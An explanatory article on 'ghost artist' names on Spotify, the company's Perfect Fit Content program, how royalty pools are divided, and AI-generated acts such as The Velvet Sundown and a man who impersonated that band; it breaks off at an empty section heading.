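# Ghost Artists, AI-Generated Acts on Spotify and the Disclosure of AI-Made Music

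## How music is published and paid for on Spotify, and what "ghost artist" means

A ghost artist is an artist name on a music streaming service whose recordings were not performed by any singer or band matching its profile. The profile often includes a portrait and a short biography, and the recordings earn royalties. Journalists have reported on such names since 2016, mostly on Spotify, the Swedish company that runs the most popular music streaming service. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, put its users at 696 million in 2025. Since 2024, when software that produces whole songs from a written request came into wide use, people have increasingly spoken of "Spotify's AI ghost artists", a phrase that conflates three practices with little in common.

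The oldest kind of ghost-artist music is made by people and need not involve AI. Session musicians or producers record the tracks, typically for a production company, which releases them under invented names. In 2022 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter found about twenty musicians behind more than 500 such names.

AI acts presented as human are newer. Someone generates songs with software, invents a singer or band to go with them and lets listeners assume that people are playing. One example is The Velvet Sundown, a supposed four-man rock band that drew millions of streams in 2025 before its profile disclosed the use of AI.

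An AI copy of a real singer differs from a ghost artist because it uses an existing performer's identity instead of an invented one. The uploader clones the voice of a singer who had no part in the recording, and the copy harms that singer. In 2023, according to GBH, Spotify and other services removed a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd after Universal Music Group invoked copyright. A September 2025 Spotify policy allows vocal impersonation only when the impersonated artist has authorized it. A made-up band that imitates nobody does not break this rule.

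Confusing ghost artists with AI acts matters most when judging what Spotify itself did. Perfect Fit Content is Spotify's internal name for cheaper music that it licensed from production companies and placed on its mood playlists. The reporting on it mostly concerns recordings by people, while the AI acts came from outside uploaders. Spotify usually answers accusations of fakery by saying that it neither creates nor owns music. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain which licensed music Spotify chose to promote, or on what terms.

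An invented name alone does not make someone a ghost artist. Musicians have long used stage names, and Spotify told NPR that it does not dictate whether they publish under a real name, a band name or a pseudonym. A singer with a stage name can still perform the songs in person. The boundary is not always clear, however. Releasing everything under one alias, as a studio pianist might, is close to using an ordinary stage name, but releasing music under fifty aliases, each with its own hometown and life story, is not.

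### What a music generator does

An AI music generator such as Suno or Udio takes a written description of a song (genre, mood, the kind of voice) and, optionally, lyrics or a snippet of audio. It returns a finished recording with singing and instruments, usually within about a minute. The user can then ask for another version, lengthen the song or replace a passage. The model has learned from a very large number of existing recordings what music matching a description sounds like, so the user needs no instrument, studio or voice. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a paper on Spotify, generative AI and cultural labor, argues that human artists struggle to compete with the speed of these tools.

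An AI-generated track is a recording whose vocals and instruments all come from an AI music generator. An AI-assisted track is one that people made while using AI for part of the work. For example, the surviving Beatles used AI to restore John Lennon's old vocal demos for "Now and Then". Many songs don't fit neatly into either category. If a person writes the words and a generator produces the vocals and instruments, the recording is AI-generated, though the song has a human author.

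Companies set different thresholds for AI use in music. DistroKid, which delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, asks for an AI credit if AI generated the vocals, an instrumental part, the lyrics, or the melody or arrangement, but not if the musician used AI only for pitch correction, mixing or mastering. A track performed by people with lyrics written by a chatbot would therefore need a credit, even though it isn't AI-generated. Tidal, a smaller streaming service, stopped paying royalties on songs made entirely with AI in June 2026. According to AfterDawn's *Tidal stops paying AI music creators* (2026), even a small human contribution keeps a song eligible. It is less clear whether human-written lyrics with an AI-generated performance would be enough.

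### From the uploader to the playlist

Spotify requires all music to come through record labels or distributors, and gives proper licensing as the reason. Distributors deliver recordings to streaming services and pass the royalties back. Spotify notes that most of them charge a fee or a commission. According to Berklee Online's *Use Spotify and DistroKid Tools to Boost Streams*, DistroKid charges no per-release fee and often forwards a track within minutes, after which Spotify typically needs two to five days to process it.

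The uploader gives the distributor the artist's name along with the recording and, as the distributor iMusician explains, indicates whether the name belongs to an existing Spotify profile. If it does not, Spotify automatically creates a new profile when the first release arrives, and nobody can create one manually.

The uploader can then claim the profile through Spotify for Artists, the company's free dashboard for musicians. Spotify asks for a link to the artist's website or social media channels and reviews the request manually, which can take a few days. Customers of its preferred distributors get access automatically. Anyone with access can choose the pictures and write a biography of up to 1,500 characters. Spotify reserves the right to remove posted material that breaks its platform rules. The biography of one AI act included an invented quotation from *Billboard* praising its music.

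The checks along this route mostly concern rights, and they mostly protect artists who are already known:

- Spotify keeps a watchlist of artists. If a release names one of them, Spotify holds it until the company delivering it confirms its rights and a reviewer clears it, as Spotify's *Why's your release not live or is held in review?* sets out.
- Because uploaders sometimes deliver music to a stranger's profile, Spotify has been testing a feature that lets artists approve releases before these list them. It is optional, and as of June 2026 Spotify offered it only to a limited group.
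- A spam filter, which Spotify announced in September 2025, tags uploaders who use tactics such as mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, and the service stops recommending their music.

Spotify's published instructions don't require uploaders to prove that a performer exists, though a distributor may ask for more. An imitation of a famous singer risks running into the watchlist, but an invented name has no owner to object to its use. Spotify's newer identity measures apply to profiles that are already public. They include a verification checkmark, introduced in April 2026, and the "AI Persona" badge, introduced in September 2026, which Spotify applies to profiles presenting an AI-generated person, regardless of how the music was made.

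Playlists can bring a published track to people who never searched for it. Spotify's staff compile the editorial playlists, and LANDR's *How do I claim my artist profile on Spotify?* describes how the team behind a profile can pitch songs for them from the dashboard. Software compiles others, such as Discover Weekly, separately for each listener. Users and outside companies also make playlists, some with hundreds of thousands of followers. A ghost artist can therefore reach a large audience even if no Spotify employee picked it, and its presence on a playlist is hard to interpret without knowing who or what compiled the list.

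### How Spotify divides the money

Spotify does not pay a fixed amount per play. It starts with what subscribers and advertisers pay, subtracts items such as taxes, card fees and sales commissions, and shares the rest with rights holders. Spotify says they receive roughly two-thirds of its music revenue, with around four-fifths of that going to the owners of recordings and one-fifth to the owners of compositions. The recording money goes to the label or distributor that delivered the track, which then pays the performer under their contract. Spotify says it has no knowledge of those contracts.

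The part of the revenue that rights holders share is the royalty pool. Spotify keeps a separate pool for each of its 180-odd markets and normally divides the recording royalties monthly, by a pro-rata rule:

payout to rights holder *i* = pool × (streams of *i* ÷ all streams)

Suppose a small country's pool for one month is $4,000 and its listeners stream songs 1,000,000 times. A singer with 100,000 of those streams earns a tenth of the pool, or $400. Now suppose a newcomer adds 250,000 streams and nothing else changes.

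| | Streams before | Payout before | Streams after | Payout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The singer | 100,000 | $400 | 100,000 | $320 |
| The newcomer | 0 | $0 | 250,000 | $800 |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | $3,600 | 900,000 | $2,880 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | $4,000 | 1,250,000 | $4,000 |

The singer has lost no listeners but earns a fifth less, as does everyone else. The $800 they lose between them goes to the newcomer. This is what people in the music business mean when they say that AI uploads or fake plays "dilute" the pool.

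The example assumes that the newcomer's streams add to existing listening. If they replace it instead, because a playlist now runs the newcomer's track in place of other people's, the total stays at 1,000,000. The newcomer takes a quarter of the pool, $1,000, and if the lost plays come evenly from everyone else, the singer drops to 75,000 streams and $300. Each newcomer stream takes more money from other artists when it replaces a stream than when it adds one, and the artists who lose playlist slots lose income directly.

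The example also assumes a fixed pool. Within a month, that is nearly true of subscription revenue, because subscribers pay the same however much they listen. It is less true of the free tier, where more listening can bring in more advertising. Over years the pool can grow, and Spotify's total payouts rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024. A new artist who drew enough new subscribers would add as much to the pool as they took from it, though background music by an unknown name seems unlikely to do that.

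Some artists' organizations have called instead for a "user-centric" system, which ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* describes. About two-thirds of each subscriber's fee would go to the rights holders of the music that subscriber played. An account that looped one track day and night could then direct only its own subscription money, whereas under the pro-rata rule it also affects how other subscribers' money is divided.

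### Which plays earn anything

Spotify counts a play as a stream once it has lasted at least 30 seconds, according to its *How your streams are counted*. Since April 2024, a recording has entered the royalty calculation only if it has had at least 1,000 streams worldwide in the previous 12 months, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*. Those streams must come from a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to make cheating harder. Streams from before the month in which the recording qualifies earn nothing. In Spotify's example, a track with 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second earns royalties only on the 500. The test applies to each recording separately and does not affect the songwriters' share.

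Someone with a single unpopular song loses very little. Spotify has no fixed rate per stream, but a common estimate of the average payout is $0.003 to $0.005, which makes 1,000 streams worth $3 to $5. The rule matters more when an uploader spreads plays across a large catalog. A thousand tracks with 900 streams each total 900,000 streams, worth perhaps $2,700 to $4,500, and now earn nothing. Spotify named such schemes as one reason for the change. The other was that tracks below the threshold had been earning three cents a month on average, money that often never reached the uploader because distributors set minimum withdrawals. Spotify put the total for these tracks at $40 million a year and now divides it among the tracks that qualify.

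Spotify pays less for recordings of rain, static and other noise than for other content. In 2023, it complained that some uploaders cut such tracks to about 30 seconds and put them one after another on playlists, so that a sleeping listener triggered repeated payments (Fortune, 2023). Noise tracks under two minutes now earn nothing, and longer ones earn 80 percent less than other content, according to Soundrop's *Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports*. Plays that bots or paid accounts generate to collect royalties, called artificial streams, earn nothing if Spotify detects them, whatever the track's length.

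None of these thresholds depends on who or what made the music. Spotify said in 2025 that it treats all music equally regardless of the tools used to make it, and Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, found that it still paid standard royalties on legitimate streams of AI-generated tracks, unlike Tidal. An AI act that passes 1,000 streams is paid from the pool by the same formula as a touring band. However, Spotify told NPR that rights holders license background music to it under agreements whose terms vary. If a supplier accepts a lower rate in return for a place on a popular playlist, Spotify pays less for those streams, and the musicians who lose the slot also lose the royalties it would have earned them.

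## Spotify's Perfect Fit Content program

Spotify introduced its playlist editors to this kind of cheaper music in 2017, after at least a year of trials, and did not tell its listeners. A trade site had reported a similar practice in 2016, and Swedish newspapers traced many of the people behind the music in 2022 and 2024. The American journalist Liz Pelly then described the program and gave its internal name in *The Ghosts in the Machine* (*Harper's*, 2025).

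### The first reports and Spotify's denial

The earliest account is *Spotify is making its own records… and putting them on playlists* (2016), from the trade site Music Business Worldwide. Several anonymous sources told it that Spotify paid a producer a flat fee, plus studio and musician costs, for tracks in a set style such as jazz, "chill" or quiet piano, usually without vocals. They said Spotify kept the master copyright, which covers the recording but not the composition. The tracks then appeared under invented names on Spotify's own playlists, one of which had almost two million followers.

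Readers could not check this, because the site had promised its sources not to print the names. Its staff had heard some of the tracks and knew of five with more than 500,000 streams each. The motive in this first version was also milder than in later retellings. The site understood that Spotify wanted quality control, so it could get exactly the sound it liked for a playlist, and that the company regarded the tracks as an experiment. The site mentioned lower payments to other rights holders only as a worry about what a larger program might do.

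The allegation reached a wider public in July 2017 through Vulture, *New York* magazine's culture site, in an article mostly about people who game streaming services. Its author, Adam K. Raymond, added a motive, writing that paying producers up front spared Spotify much larger royalty checks and tricked listeners into thinking the artists existed. He gave no new evidence. When Billboard asked for his sources, he cited the 2016 report, according to SPIN's *Spotify Responds To Fraud Accusations* (2017).

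Spotify called the story "categorically untrue" and said it had never "created 'fake' artists and put them on Spotify playlists". It added that it owned no rights, was not a record label, and paid royalties on every track in its playlists. This contradicts the 2016 report's claim that Spotify owned the recordings. Later reporting found that outside companies supplied the music and has not supported that claim. But Spotify did not deny that its playlists included invented names, or say that it paid every supplier at the same rate.

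Two days later Music Business Worldwide published 50 names it believed were invented. Together they had more than 520 million streams, worth over $3 million at ordinary rates. The site used a crude test, suspecting any act with millions of plays, only a few tracks and no trace elsewhere online, and it conceded that nobody could be sure from the outside. Unnamed music executives told it that some of the people behind the names accepted "insanely low margins". The executives had an interest in the matter, because their companies were losing playlist slots to this music.

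Firmer evidence came from the public database of BMI, an American organization that collects royalties for songwriters. In *So… who's actually behind Spotify's fake artists?*, Music Business Worldwide reported that titles by eight suspect acts matched songs credited there to the same two writers, Andreas Romdhane and Josef Svedlund. Eight such matches are almost certainly not a coincidence. The two were Stockholm producers who had worked on songs for Kelly Clarkson and Westlife. The eight acts' music had drawn more than 75 million streams.

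Real musicians were behind at least some of the invented performers, and Spotify's side used that as a defense. A spokesperson told NPR that the artists "clearly do exist", according to MPR News' *Spotify is accused of creating fake artists* (2017). Sources at the company compared the names to J.K. Rowling publishing novels as Robert Galbraith. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that this comparison is weak because readers know who wrote the Galbraith books.

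Jeff Price, founder of the royalty company Audiam, doubted the story for a different reason. He told NPR that Spotify could profit only by secretly owning both the recordings and the compositions, and that a company preparing to go public would not take that risk. This is a good objection to the 2016 version of the story, but it does not apply to the arrangement Pelly later described, in which an outside company owns the recordings and charges Spotify less for them.

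By the end of 2017, according to Harper's, the music writer David Turner had used analytics data to show that tracks from Epidemic Sound had largely replaced well-known artists such as Brian Eno and Jon Hopkins on Spotify's official "Ambient Chill" playlist. The data did not show the reason for the change. Epidemic is a Swedish company with a subscription library of background music for videos, advertising and shops.

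### The people behind the names

Dagens Nyheter went further in 2022 by comparing streaming data with records from STIM, the Swedish counterpart of BMI. Songwriters register their works with such societies to collect royalties, so the records can connect an invented performer to a real composer. That is how the newspaper arrived at about twenty songwriters behind more than 500 names. One of them had written music for 62 different "artists" and was reaching 7.7 million listeners a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Remember Spotify's fake artists?*

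The newspaper had also obtained a list of 830 names linked to a single label, Firefly Entertainment, based in Karlstad, Sweden. At least 495 of them had music on Spotify's own playlists. The true number was probably higher, because the reporters had examined only 100 of several thousand such playlists. Firefly's annual revenue had grown tenfold in three years, to about $7 million.

The reason Spotify's editors chose so much of this music was harder to establish. Dagens Nyheter reported that one of Firefly's founders had a close personal relationship with Nick Holmstén, who oversaw Spotify's playlist strategy before leaving in 2019. Firefly's chief executive, Peter Classon, denied that this or any other connection influenced the playlists. Copyright records could not settle the question because they identify a song's writer but not an editor's reasons or the price of a license.

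In the same month another Swedish newspaper, Svenska Dagbladet, reported that Spotify had directly commissioned the musician Christer Sandelin in 2015 to make instrumental music for its chillout playlists. Sandelin went on to own a label, Chillmi, whose 2,500 songs had more than 2.5 billion streams. Music Business Worldwide took the report as vindication of its 2016 story. The report supports the story's claim that Spotify commissioned music, but does not show that Spotify owned the recordings. The commission is hard to reconcile with Spotify's denial, though Spotify could still argue that ordering a track from a producer did not "create" the artist.

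The most prolific known composer of this music is Johan Röhr, a Swede who had previously conducted on pop stars' tours. According to a March 2024 Dagens Nyheter report, recounted in Music Business Worldwide's *This 'secret' composer is behind 650 fake artists on Spotify*, he had released more than 2,700 songs under at least 656 artist names, with some 15 billion streams. That put him among the 100 most-streamed artists in Spotify's history, ahead of Michael Jackson and Metallica. His songs were on at least 144 official playlists, and he had made 41 of the 270 tracks on "Stress Relief", which had 1.45 million followers.

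Röhr declined to be interviewed. The label behind the music, Overtone Studios, belongs to Epidemic Sound, and its chief executive confirmed the pseudonyms but called many of them old and inactive. Spotify's Nordic head of communications, Julia Levander, said that artists may publish under any name and that demand for such music was growing. She added that the music appeared mainly in Spotify's "Focus" section, which limited competition with artists from traditional popular genres. This would help rock bands more than pianists or ambient musicians, whose listeners are likely to use those playlists.

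Some of the artist names came with biographies. When Pelly visited Dagens Nyheter in 2023, its technology editor, Linus Larsson, showed her the profile of "Ekfat", whose music came out mostly through Firefly. The biography described a classically trained Icelandic beat maker who had graduated from the "Reykjavik music conservatory", joined a crew called the Smekkleysa Lo-Fi Rockers in 2017, and released music only on limited-edition cassettes until 2019. Larsson told her it was "completely made up". Ekfat's tracks were on official playlists such as "Lo-Fi House", and one had passed four million streams.

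### How the program worked

Pelly spent more than a year investigating the relationship between the production companies and Spotify, which the Swedish reporting had left unclear. She interviewed former employees, read internal records and Slack messages, and talked to musicians who made the recordings. The internal material is stronger evidence of intent than copyright records because staff wrote it for one another. However, most of her sources are anonymous, former employees may hold grudges, and she published no contract or royalty rate. In its replies to her, Spotify disputed her account of the program's aims and the pressure on editors, but not the program's existence.

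Spotify was paying about 70 percent of its revenue to labels and publishers and had yet to turn a profit. According to a source close to the company, its own research showed that many users did not come for particular artists or albums and wanted something to study or cook dinner to. Pelly infers that the program probably grew out of this finding, since paying full-price royalties would seem wasteful if people were only half listening.

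Spotify began by licensing music from production companies. Internal messages included the names of at least a dozen suppliers, including Firefly, Epidemic and Queenstreet Content, the company of Romdhane and Svedlund. The amateur detectives of 2017 had therefore found genuine PFC suppliers without knowing the program's name. By 2022 Queenstreet was reportedly bringing in more than $10 million a year. One supplier's subsidiary also delivered music to Apple Music and Amazon Music, which may mean other services used cheap background tracks in a similar way, though Pelly does not show that they did.

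When a new supplier signed up, senior staff notified the editors. They wrote of one, Myndstream, "Please prioritize adding from these as this is a new partner," and asked colleagues to set up their filters for tracks from another, Slumber Group. Spotify told Harper's that its licensing agreements do not promise placement on any playlist. The messages do not contradict this, because managers can ask for placement that a contract does not promise.

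Editors worked from a dashboard that listed each playlist's plays, likes, saves and skips. A few months after Spotify introduced the program to them in 2017, a new column near the top showed how far each playlist had taken up PFC. The internal description was "music commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins". This phrase is probably the most telling evidence in the article, since it makes cost part of the definition. Quality control, the motive given in 2016, would not have required any mention of margins.

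The requests then grew more insistent. One former employee remembered that links first came with assurances that there was no pressure, and later with the argument that a track matched the playlist's style, so editors might as well use it if it worked. Another former editor did not know where the music came from, only that adding it mattered to the company. A third source described managers' attitude as replacing more and more tracks as long as the numbers didn't drop, because "if the user doesn't notice, then it's fine".

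Some editors did not want to take part. According to Pelly, Spotify began hiring others who seemed less bothered by the program and gave them the mood and activity playlists. Spotify denies that it encouraged staff to add PFC and that editors were unhappy with the program. The first denial is hard to reconcile with the Myndstream message. The evidence against the second is the accounts of several former employees.

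A small team called Strategic Programming, or "StraP", eventually took over the program. In 2023 it had ten members and monitored several hundred playlists. More than 150 of these consisted almost entirely of PFC music, including "Deep Focus", "Cocktail Jazz", "Bossa Nova Dinner", "Deep Sleep" and "Morning Stretch". The team also kept a "wishlist for PFC partners", which suggests that suppliers were making some tracks to order, not only supplying existing ones.

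Slack messages show the team analyzing PFC's share of all streams quarter by quarter and discussing how to raise it. Spotify denies that it is trying to increase this share. When Harper's asked why staff tracked it across hundreds of playlists, a spokesperson answered that the company was "data driven in all that we do". That could explain the tracking, but not why the team discussed ways to increase the share.

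Managers justified the program to staff by saying that PFC served only as background music, so listeners wouldn't know the difference, and that too little music was available for such playlists. Internal figures partly support the first claim, since Spotify tracked PFC across playlists for activities such as sleep, study and meditation. Pelly rejects the second, because Spotify already carried plenty of ambient, jazz, classical and lo-fi music. Not all staff were persuaded either, and in a Slack channel about the ethics of streaming, one employee wondered how many plays the program was taking from "normal" artists.

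In its defense, Spotify told NPR in 2025 that mood and background music met a real demand and made up a very small portion of the music on its platform, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). But a share of the catalog is a poor guide to a share of listening. Röhr's 2,700 songs would be less than 0.01 percent of the 30 million tracks Spotify carried in 2016, yet people have streamed them 15 billion times. PFC's share of all streams would settle the matter, but Spotify has tracked that figure without publishing it.

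### Sessions, fees and rights

A jazz musician whom Pelly met in Brooklyn had a one-year contract to record anonymous tracks for one of the suppliers. He had never heard the term PFC and called the work his "Spotify playlist gig". The company sent him links to the playlists it was aiming for, which often already contained music of this kind, and he wrote new pieces in the same style, mostly while lying on his couch. Once he had enough, he recorded them at a studio with a pianist, a bassist and a drummer, along with an engineer and usually someone from the company. They recorded nearly everything in one take, about fifteen tracks in an hour or two. The most common instruction was to play more simply, and he said the goal was "to be as milquetoast as possible."

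He compared the work with playing weddings and corporate events, which is a fair defense of musicians earning a living from work that isn't considered art, but he also called the system "shameful". Spotify told Pelly that musicians have published under band names and pseudonyms for decades, but the ones she interviewed did not regard these tracks as part of their artistic output. One composer compared them to the soundalikes that advertisers order as cheaper versions of famous songs.

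Terms varied by supplier. A composer for Epidemic Sound said that his payments were routinely around $1,700 and that Epidemic bought the tracks outright, including the master. Epidemic splits the royalties it collects from streaming services fifty-fifty with its artists, but his checks for those tracks were smaller than for his other music. Epidemic also does not work with members of performance-rights organizations, which collect money for songwriters when broadcasters and venues play their songs. He took the job because he badly needed one, and it paid better than the successful independent labels he had worked with.

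Epidemic also required this composer to release the tracks under his real artist name, on his existing profile. A PFC track can therefore come from an identifiable performer, so PFC and ghost artists only partly overlap. He said the playlists brought his profile many plays, but that few of those listeners explored his other work.

An ambient musician at a different supplier did worse. The company offered him a couple of hundred dollars per track with no share in the master, and released the music under several aliases. Each track took him a few hours, and he earned a couple of thousand dollars in all. One of the tracks drew many millions of streams. At Spotify's usual payouts, even two million plays would bring in perhaps $6,000 to $10,000, and somewhat less at a discounted rate. He also got none of the publishing rights, though the company had included a percentage of them when it pitched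 the deal. He wasn't credited on the recordings, so anyone who might have hired him because of their success couldn't see that he had worked on them.

### What the discount is worth

No one outside Spotify and its suppliers knows the size of the discount, so any estimate of the gain has to use assumed numbers. The calculation itself is short. Let *r* be the share of revenue that a service pays in royalties at its usual rates, *s* the share of streams that come from discounted music, and *d* the discount. If the service keeps the difference, it saves, as a share of revenue:

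saving = *r* × *s* × *d*

As an illustration, suppose a service takes in $100 and pays out 70 percent in royalties, and that a tenth of its streams earn half the usual rate. Those streams would have earned $7 and now earn $3.50, so the royalty bill falls from $70 to $66.50. The amount left for staff, servers and profit rises from $30 to $33.50, an increase of almost 12 percent.

Smaller assumptions give much smaller savings, shown here in points of revenue:

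| Share of streams at a discount | 25% discount | 50% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 3.50 |

Based on the $10 billion Spotify paid out in 2024, music that costs it half as much would save about $50 million a year even with only 1 percent of streams, and about $500 million with 10 percent.

Spotify gains from cheaper tracks only if its agreements let it keep the difference. If it had to pay out the whole royalty pool regardless, cheaper tracks would leave more for everyone else. The internal phrase "improved margins" implies that Spotify does keep the difference, as does another document Pelly saw, which described one supplier as a "high margin" licensor. Who keeps the money makes little difference to the musicians whose tracks lose their places. In the example, they would lose the whole $7, with half going to the supplier and half to Spotify.

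The program may also help Spotify negotiate with the major labels, a benefit the formula leaves out. When the first reports appeared, Spotify was out of contract with all three and disputing their share of its revenue. One of the anonymous executives who spoke to Music Business Worldwide in 2017 believed the cheaper tracks were also meant to weaken the labels' influence. A service that can fill its most popular mood playlists without major-label music is in a stronger position in such talks, though none of the documents Pelly describes gives this as a purpose.

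### Discovery Mode

In 2020 Spotify publicly introduced another discount program, Discovery Mode. A musician or label accepts a lower royalty rate on chosen tracks, and in return Spotify's software recommends those tracks more often. The performers are usually who they claim to be, and they or their labels decide to take part. PFC, by contrast, relied on editors and on suppliers whose terms were secret.

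Spotify does not label tracks in Perfect Fit Content or Discovery Mode, so a listener who hears a song through Discovery Mode cannot tell that a lower royalty rate helped get it recommended. Pelly told NPR that streaming services should label both music made entirely by AI and music they recommend because of a deal for lower royalties. Musicians, campaigners and lawmakers have criticized Discovery Mode, which has also drawn legal action.

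### AI and the PFC suppliers

None of this reporting shows that AI made the music. Pelly's sources described studio sessions and working composers, and the copyright records led to musicians with long careers. Most of the tracks reporters traced also came out before song generators were in wide use. Copyright records alone would not prove that people performed the music, since they name a piece's writer but not how it was recorded. Pelly suspected that some of the generic profile pictures were AI-generated, but that would not be evidence that the music was.

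Her article discusses AI mainly as a future possibility. A former playlist editor told her that software could now probably do the job. Epidemic Sound indicated in its public materials that it planned to let its composers generate tracks with AI tools, while promising its artists that technology would never replace them.

Epidemic Sound has since added AI tools to its products, though it states that it does not deal in AI-generated music and that real artists made all of its more than 50,000 tracks. In September 2025 it launched Adapt, an AI tool that lets customers shorten or rearrange one of its tracks and change the track's mood or instruments. The company says it has set up a $1 million fund to pay artists for these adaptations. Another tool, Studio, puts together soundtracks for videos, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Epidemic Sound unveils AI 'Studio' tool to generate video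 soundtracks*.

By April 2026, Epidemic Sound's own researchers were discussing Adapt as a music generation model in posts the company published. An adapted track is AI-assisted, but the more of its instruments a customer replaces, the less of the original recording is left. Epidemic markets these tools to people who make videos, a separate business from delivering finished tracks to Spotify, so they are little evidence of what is on the playlists. Harper's reported no use of AI in making the music of Firefly, Queenstreet and the other suppliers.

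## AI-generated acts that were presented as human performers

Unlike the production companies whose music appears on Spotify's mood playlists, the makers of the AI acts uploaded songs through ordinary distributors, without any known deal with Spotify, and depended on other people's playlists and recommendation software to find listeners. The best-documented case is The Velvet Sundown, which passed a million monthly listeners about a month after its first album. Much of what people remember about it, including angry claims that the band was human, came from a man who by his own account had nothing to do with the music.

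### The Velvet Sundown and the first doubts

The first album, *Floating on Echoes*, came out on June 5, 2025, and the second, *Dust and Silence*, fifteen days later. Both were gentle 1970s-style rock. The makers listed four members on the Spotify profile: singer Gabe Farrow, guitarist Lennie West, bassist Milo Rains and percussionist Orion "Rio" Del Mar. The profile also had Spotify's older "Verified Artist" mark, which at the time meant only that someone had claimed the profile.

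In late June, a Reddit user suggested that a band with about 300,000 monthly listeners on Spotify was entirely AI-generated. (Monthly listeners are the number of different people who played an artist in the past 28 days.) In *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?*, the music writer Chris Dalla Riva describes looking into the claim and agreeing with it.

Searches for the names of The Velvet Sundown's four supposed members produced no results, according to MusicRadar's *There's not a shred of evidence on the internet that this band*. In the biography, the makers compared the band's concerts to "lucid dreams", but nobody had seen the band perform. They also invented a quotation that they attributed to *Billboard*. Stereogum's *AI-Generated Psych-Rock Band The Velvet Sundown Rack Up Hundreds Of Thousands* (2025) pointed out that the writing, production and performance credits listed only the band's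 name.

An Instagram account with pictures of the four men appeared on June 27. The instruments had no brand names, one guitar lacked a tuning peg, and the drummer appeared twice in one photograph, according to Chameleon's *The Velvet Sundown* (2026), a podcast episode about the affair. The makers may not have run this account. Stereogum treated it as theirs, but The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025) concluded that it probably belonged to someone else, although the makers used the same pictures on their official accounts.

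Deezer, a French streaming service with its own software for detecting AI music, put a notice on *Dust and Silence* that some tracks might be AI-generated. This was the only clue about the recordings themselves, and it was better evidence than the fake photographs and silly biography, which a real but secretive musician could also have used.

The sound of the music was less conclusive evidence of AI use. A reporter for the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, found the song "Dust on the Wind" catchy and did not immediately recognize it as AI-generated. MusicRadar's writer heard the lo-fi sound typical of Suno but thought the songs could pass unnoticed between two real ones on a playlist.

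### How the songs reached Discover Weekly

Many people first heard the Velvet Sundown in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalized playlist. This probably began with playlists made by users. MusicRadar reported that the band's tracks were on more than 30 popular playlists run by anonymous curators, with themes such as television soundtracks and the Vietnam War. More than half a million listeners had saved them. The Fader called the playlists "Spotify-generated", but MusicRadar, Stereogum and NPR attributed them to outside users.

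Dalla Riva examined one playlist, "Vietnam War Music", which consisted mostly of music from the period by acts such as Creedence Clearwater Revival and the Rolling Stones, with Velvet Sundown songs scattered among them. Someone who searched for Vietnam-era music and shuffled the playlist would occasionally hear an unfamiliar song and assume it was an obscure one from the period.

Spotify's software can use plays of this kind. Spotify's *Humans + Machines* explains that the company's personalization algorithms use songs' audio attributes and look for songs that people often listen to together, then combine this with each user's history. In WIRED's *How Spotify chooses what makes it onto your Discover Weekly playlist*, Edward Newett, the engineer who created Discover Weekly, also described modeling the data in users' playlists.

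The route was therefore probably this:

1. A curator puts a Velvet Sundown song between two classics on a playlist with many followers.
2. Followers leave the playlist running, and the song collects plays alongside the classics.
3. The software treats the three songs as related, because they share playlists and listeners and perhaps also sound alike.
4. It recommends the new song to other people who play the classics.

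Each step fits what Spotify has published, but nobody outside the company has seen the data for these songs. Bots may also have provided some of the early plays. The man who later impersonated the band wrote that he and a friend bought bot plays for their own AI band in 2024. This seemed to make Spotify recommend the songs to real users, though the effect did not last. Dalla Riva thinks The Velvet Sundown probably did not buy its plays. He noticed that the playlists seemed to come from only a few accounts and suspects, without proof, that the band's makers ran those accounts.

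These events could have happened without a decision by any Spotify employee. The company told AFP that it does not "prioritise or benefit financially from music created using AI tools". The claim about financial benefit is correct for ordinary royalties, because Spotify keeps about a third of its music revenue whoever gets the streams. The claim about priority is harder to assess. Spotify's software recommended these songs to people who had never heard of the band, but there is no evidence that it favored the songs because AI had made them.

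### The impostor

The most quoted statements about The Velvet Sundown came from an X account that the band's makers did not control. The man who ran it called himself Andrew Frelon, from the French word for hornet. Chameleon identifies him as Tim Boucher, an American artist living near Quebec City who had worked in online safety.

On June 29 Boucher read that the band had almost no presence on social media, and he decided to create one. As he explains in a confession that also appears in Webworm's *Rolling Stone Gets Hoaxed About a Hoax*, he renamed an old X account, copied the band's pictures onto it and had ChatGPT write a furious thread attacking journalists for not contacting "us". In it he described songs written in "a cramped bungalow in California" and insisted that every chord, lyric and mistake was human. He then liked every mention of the band he could find so that reporters would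 notice him. His posts received a million impressions within two days.

Stereogum added the thread to its article, warning that it could not confirm the connection but thought it likely because the account dated from March. The guess was reasonable but wrong. Boucher's account was older because he had once used it for another project. The makers opened theirs only in June, linked to it from their Spotify profile, probably on June 30, and announced the next day that only their own accounts were official.

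Following that link would have exposed him, but Boucher says very few journalists asked about it. He told those who did that the band was a collective and "deeply divided" over his approach. He also learned to ask reporters for their deadlines and send his answers about an hour before, leaving little time for checks.

On July 2 Boucher gave two telephone interviews. The *Washington Post* reporter pressed him about his ties to the band, and he could offer nothing the paper could verify. The *Rolling Stone* reporter was more interested in whether the band had used Suno. Boucher gradually "admitted" that it had and called the project an "art hoax", though he knew nothing about how the songs were made. *Rolling Stone* published his claims as an exclusive, then changed the headline and added a correction after he confessed on July 3.

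Some of his inventions persisted after the correction. David Mouriquand's Euronews article *The Velvet Sundown explained* attributes the angry thread to the band and concludes that the band lied about using AI. Dalla Riva, who wrote before the confession, relied on the *Rolling Stone* interview for his claim that the makers had paid for a Suno subscription to keep the same singer's voice on every track. That may be true, but the makers have never named their software. Deezer's tool recognizes music from Suno, Udio and similar generators, and Boucher himself could only call Suno the most likely one.

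Two weeks later Boucher published another post, claiming he had made The Velvet Sundown after all, as a commissioned test of whether AI bands could earn money. Press Gazette's *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* notes that he had tagged the post "satire", and he told the CBC reporter that it was untrue. The reporter, who had checked his identity on a video call and spoken to a friend of his, believes he was not behind the band, but Chameleon's host is less sure.

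### What the makers said

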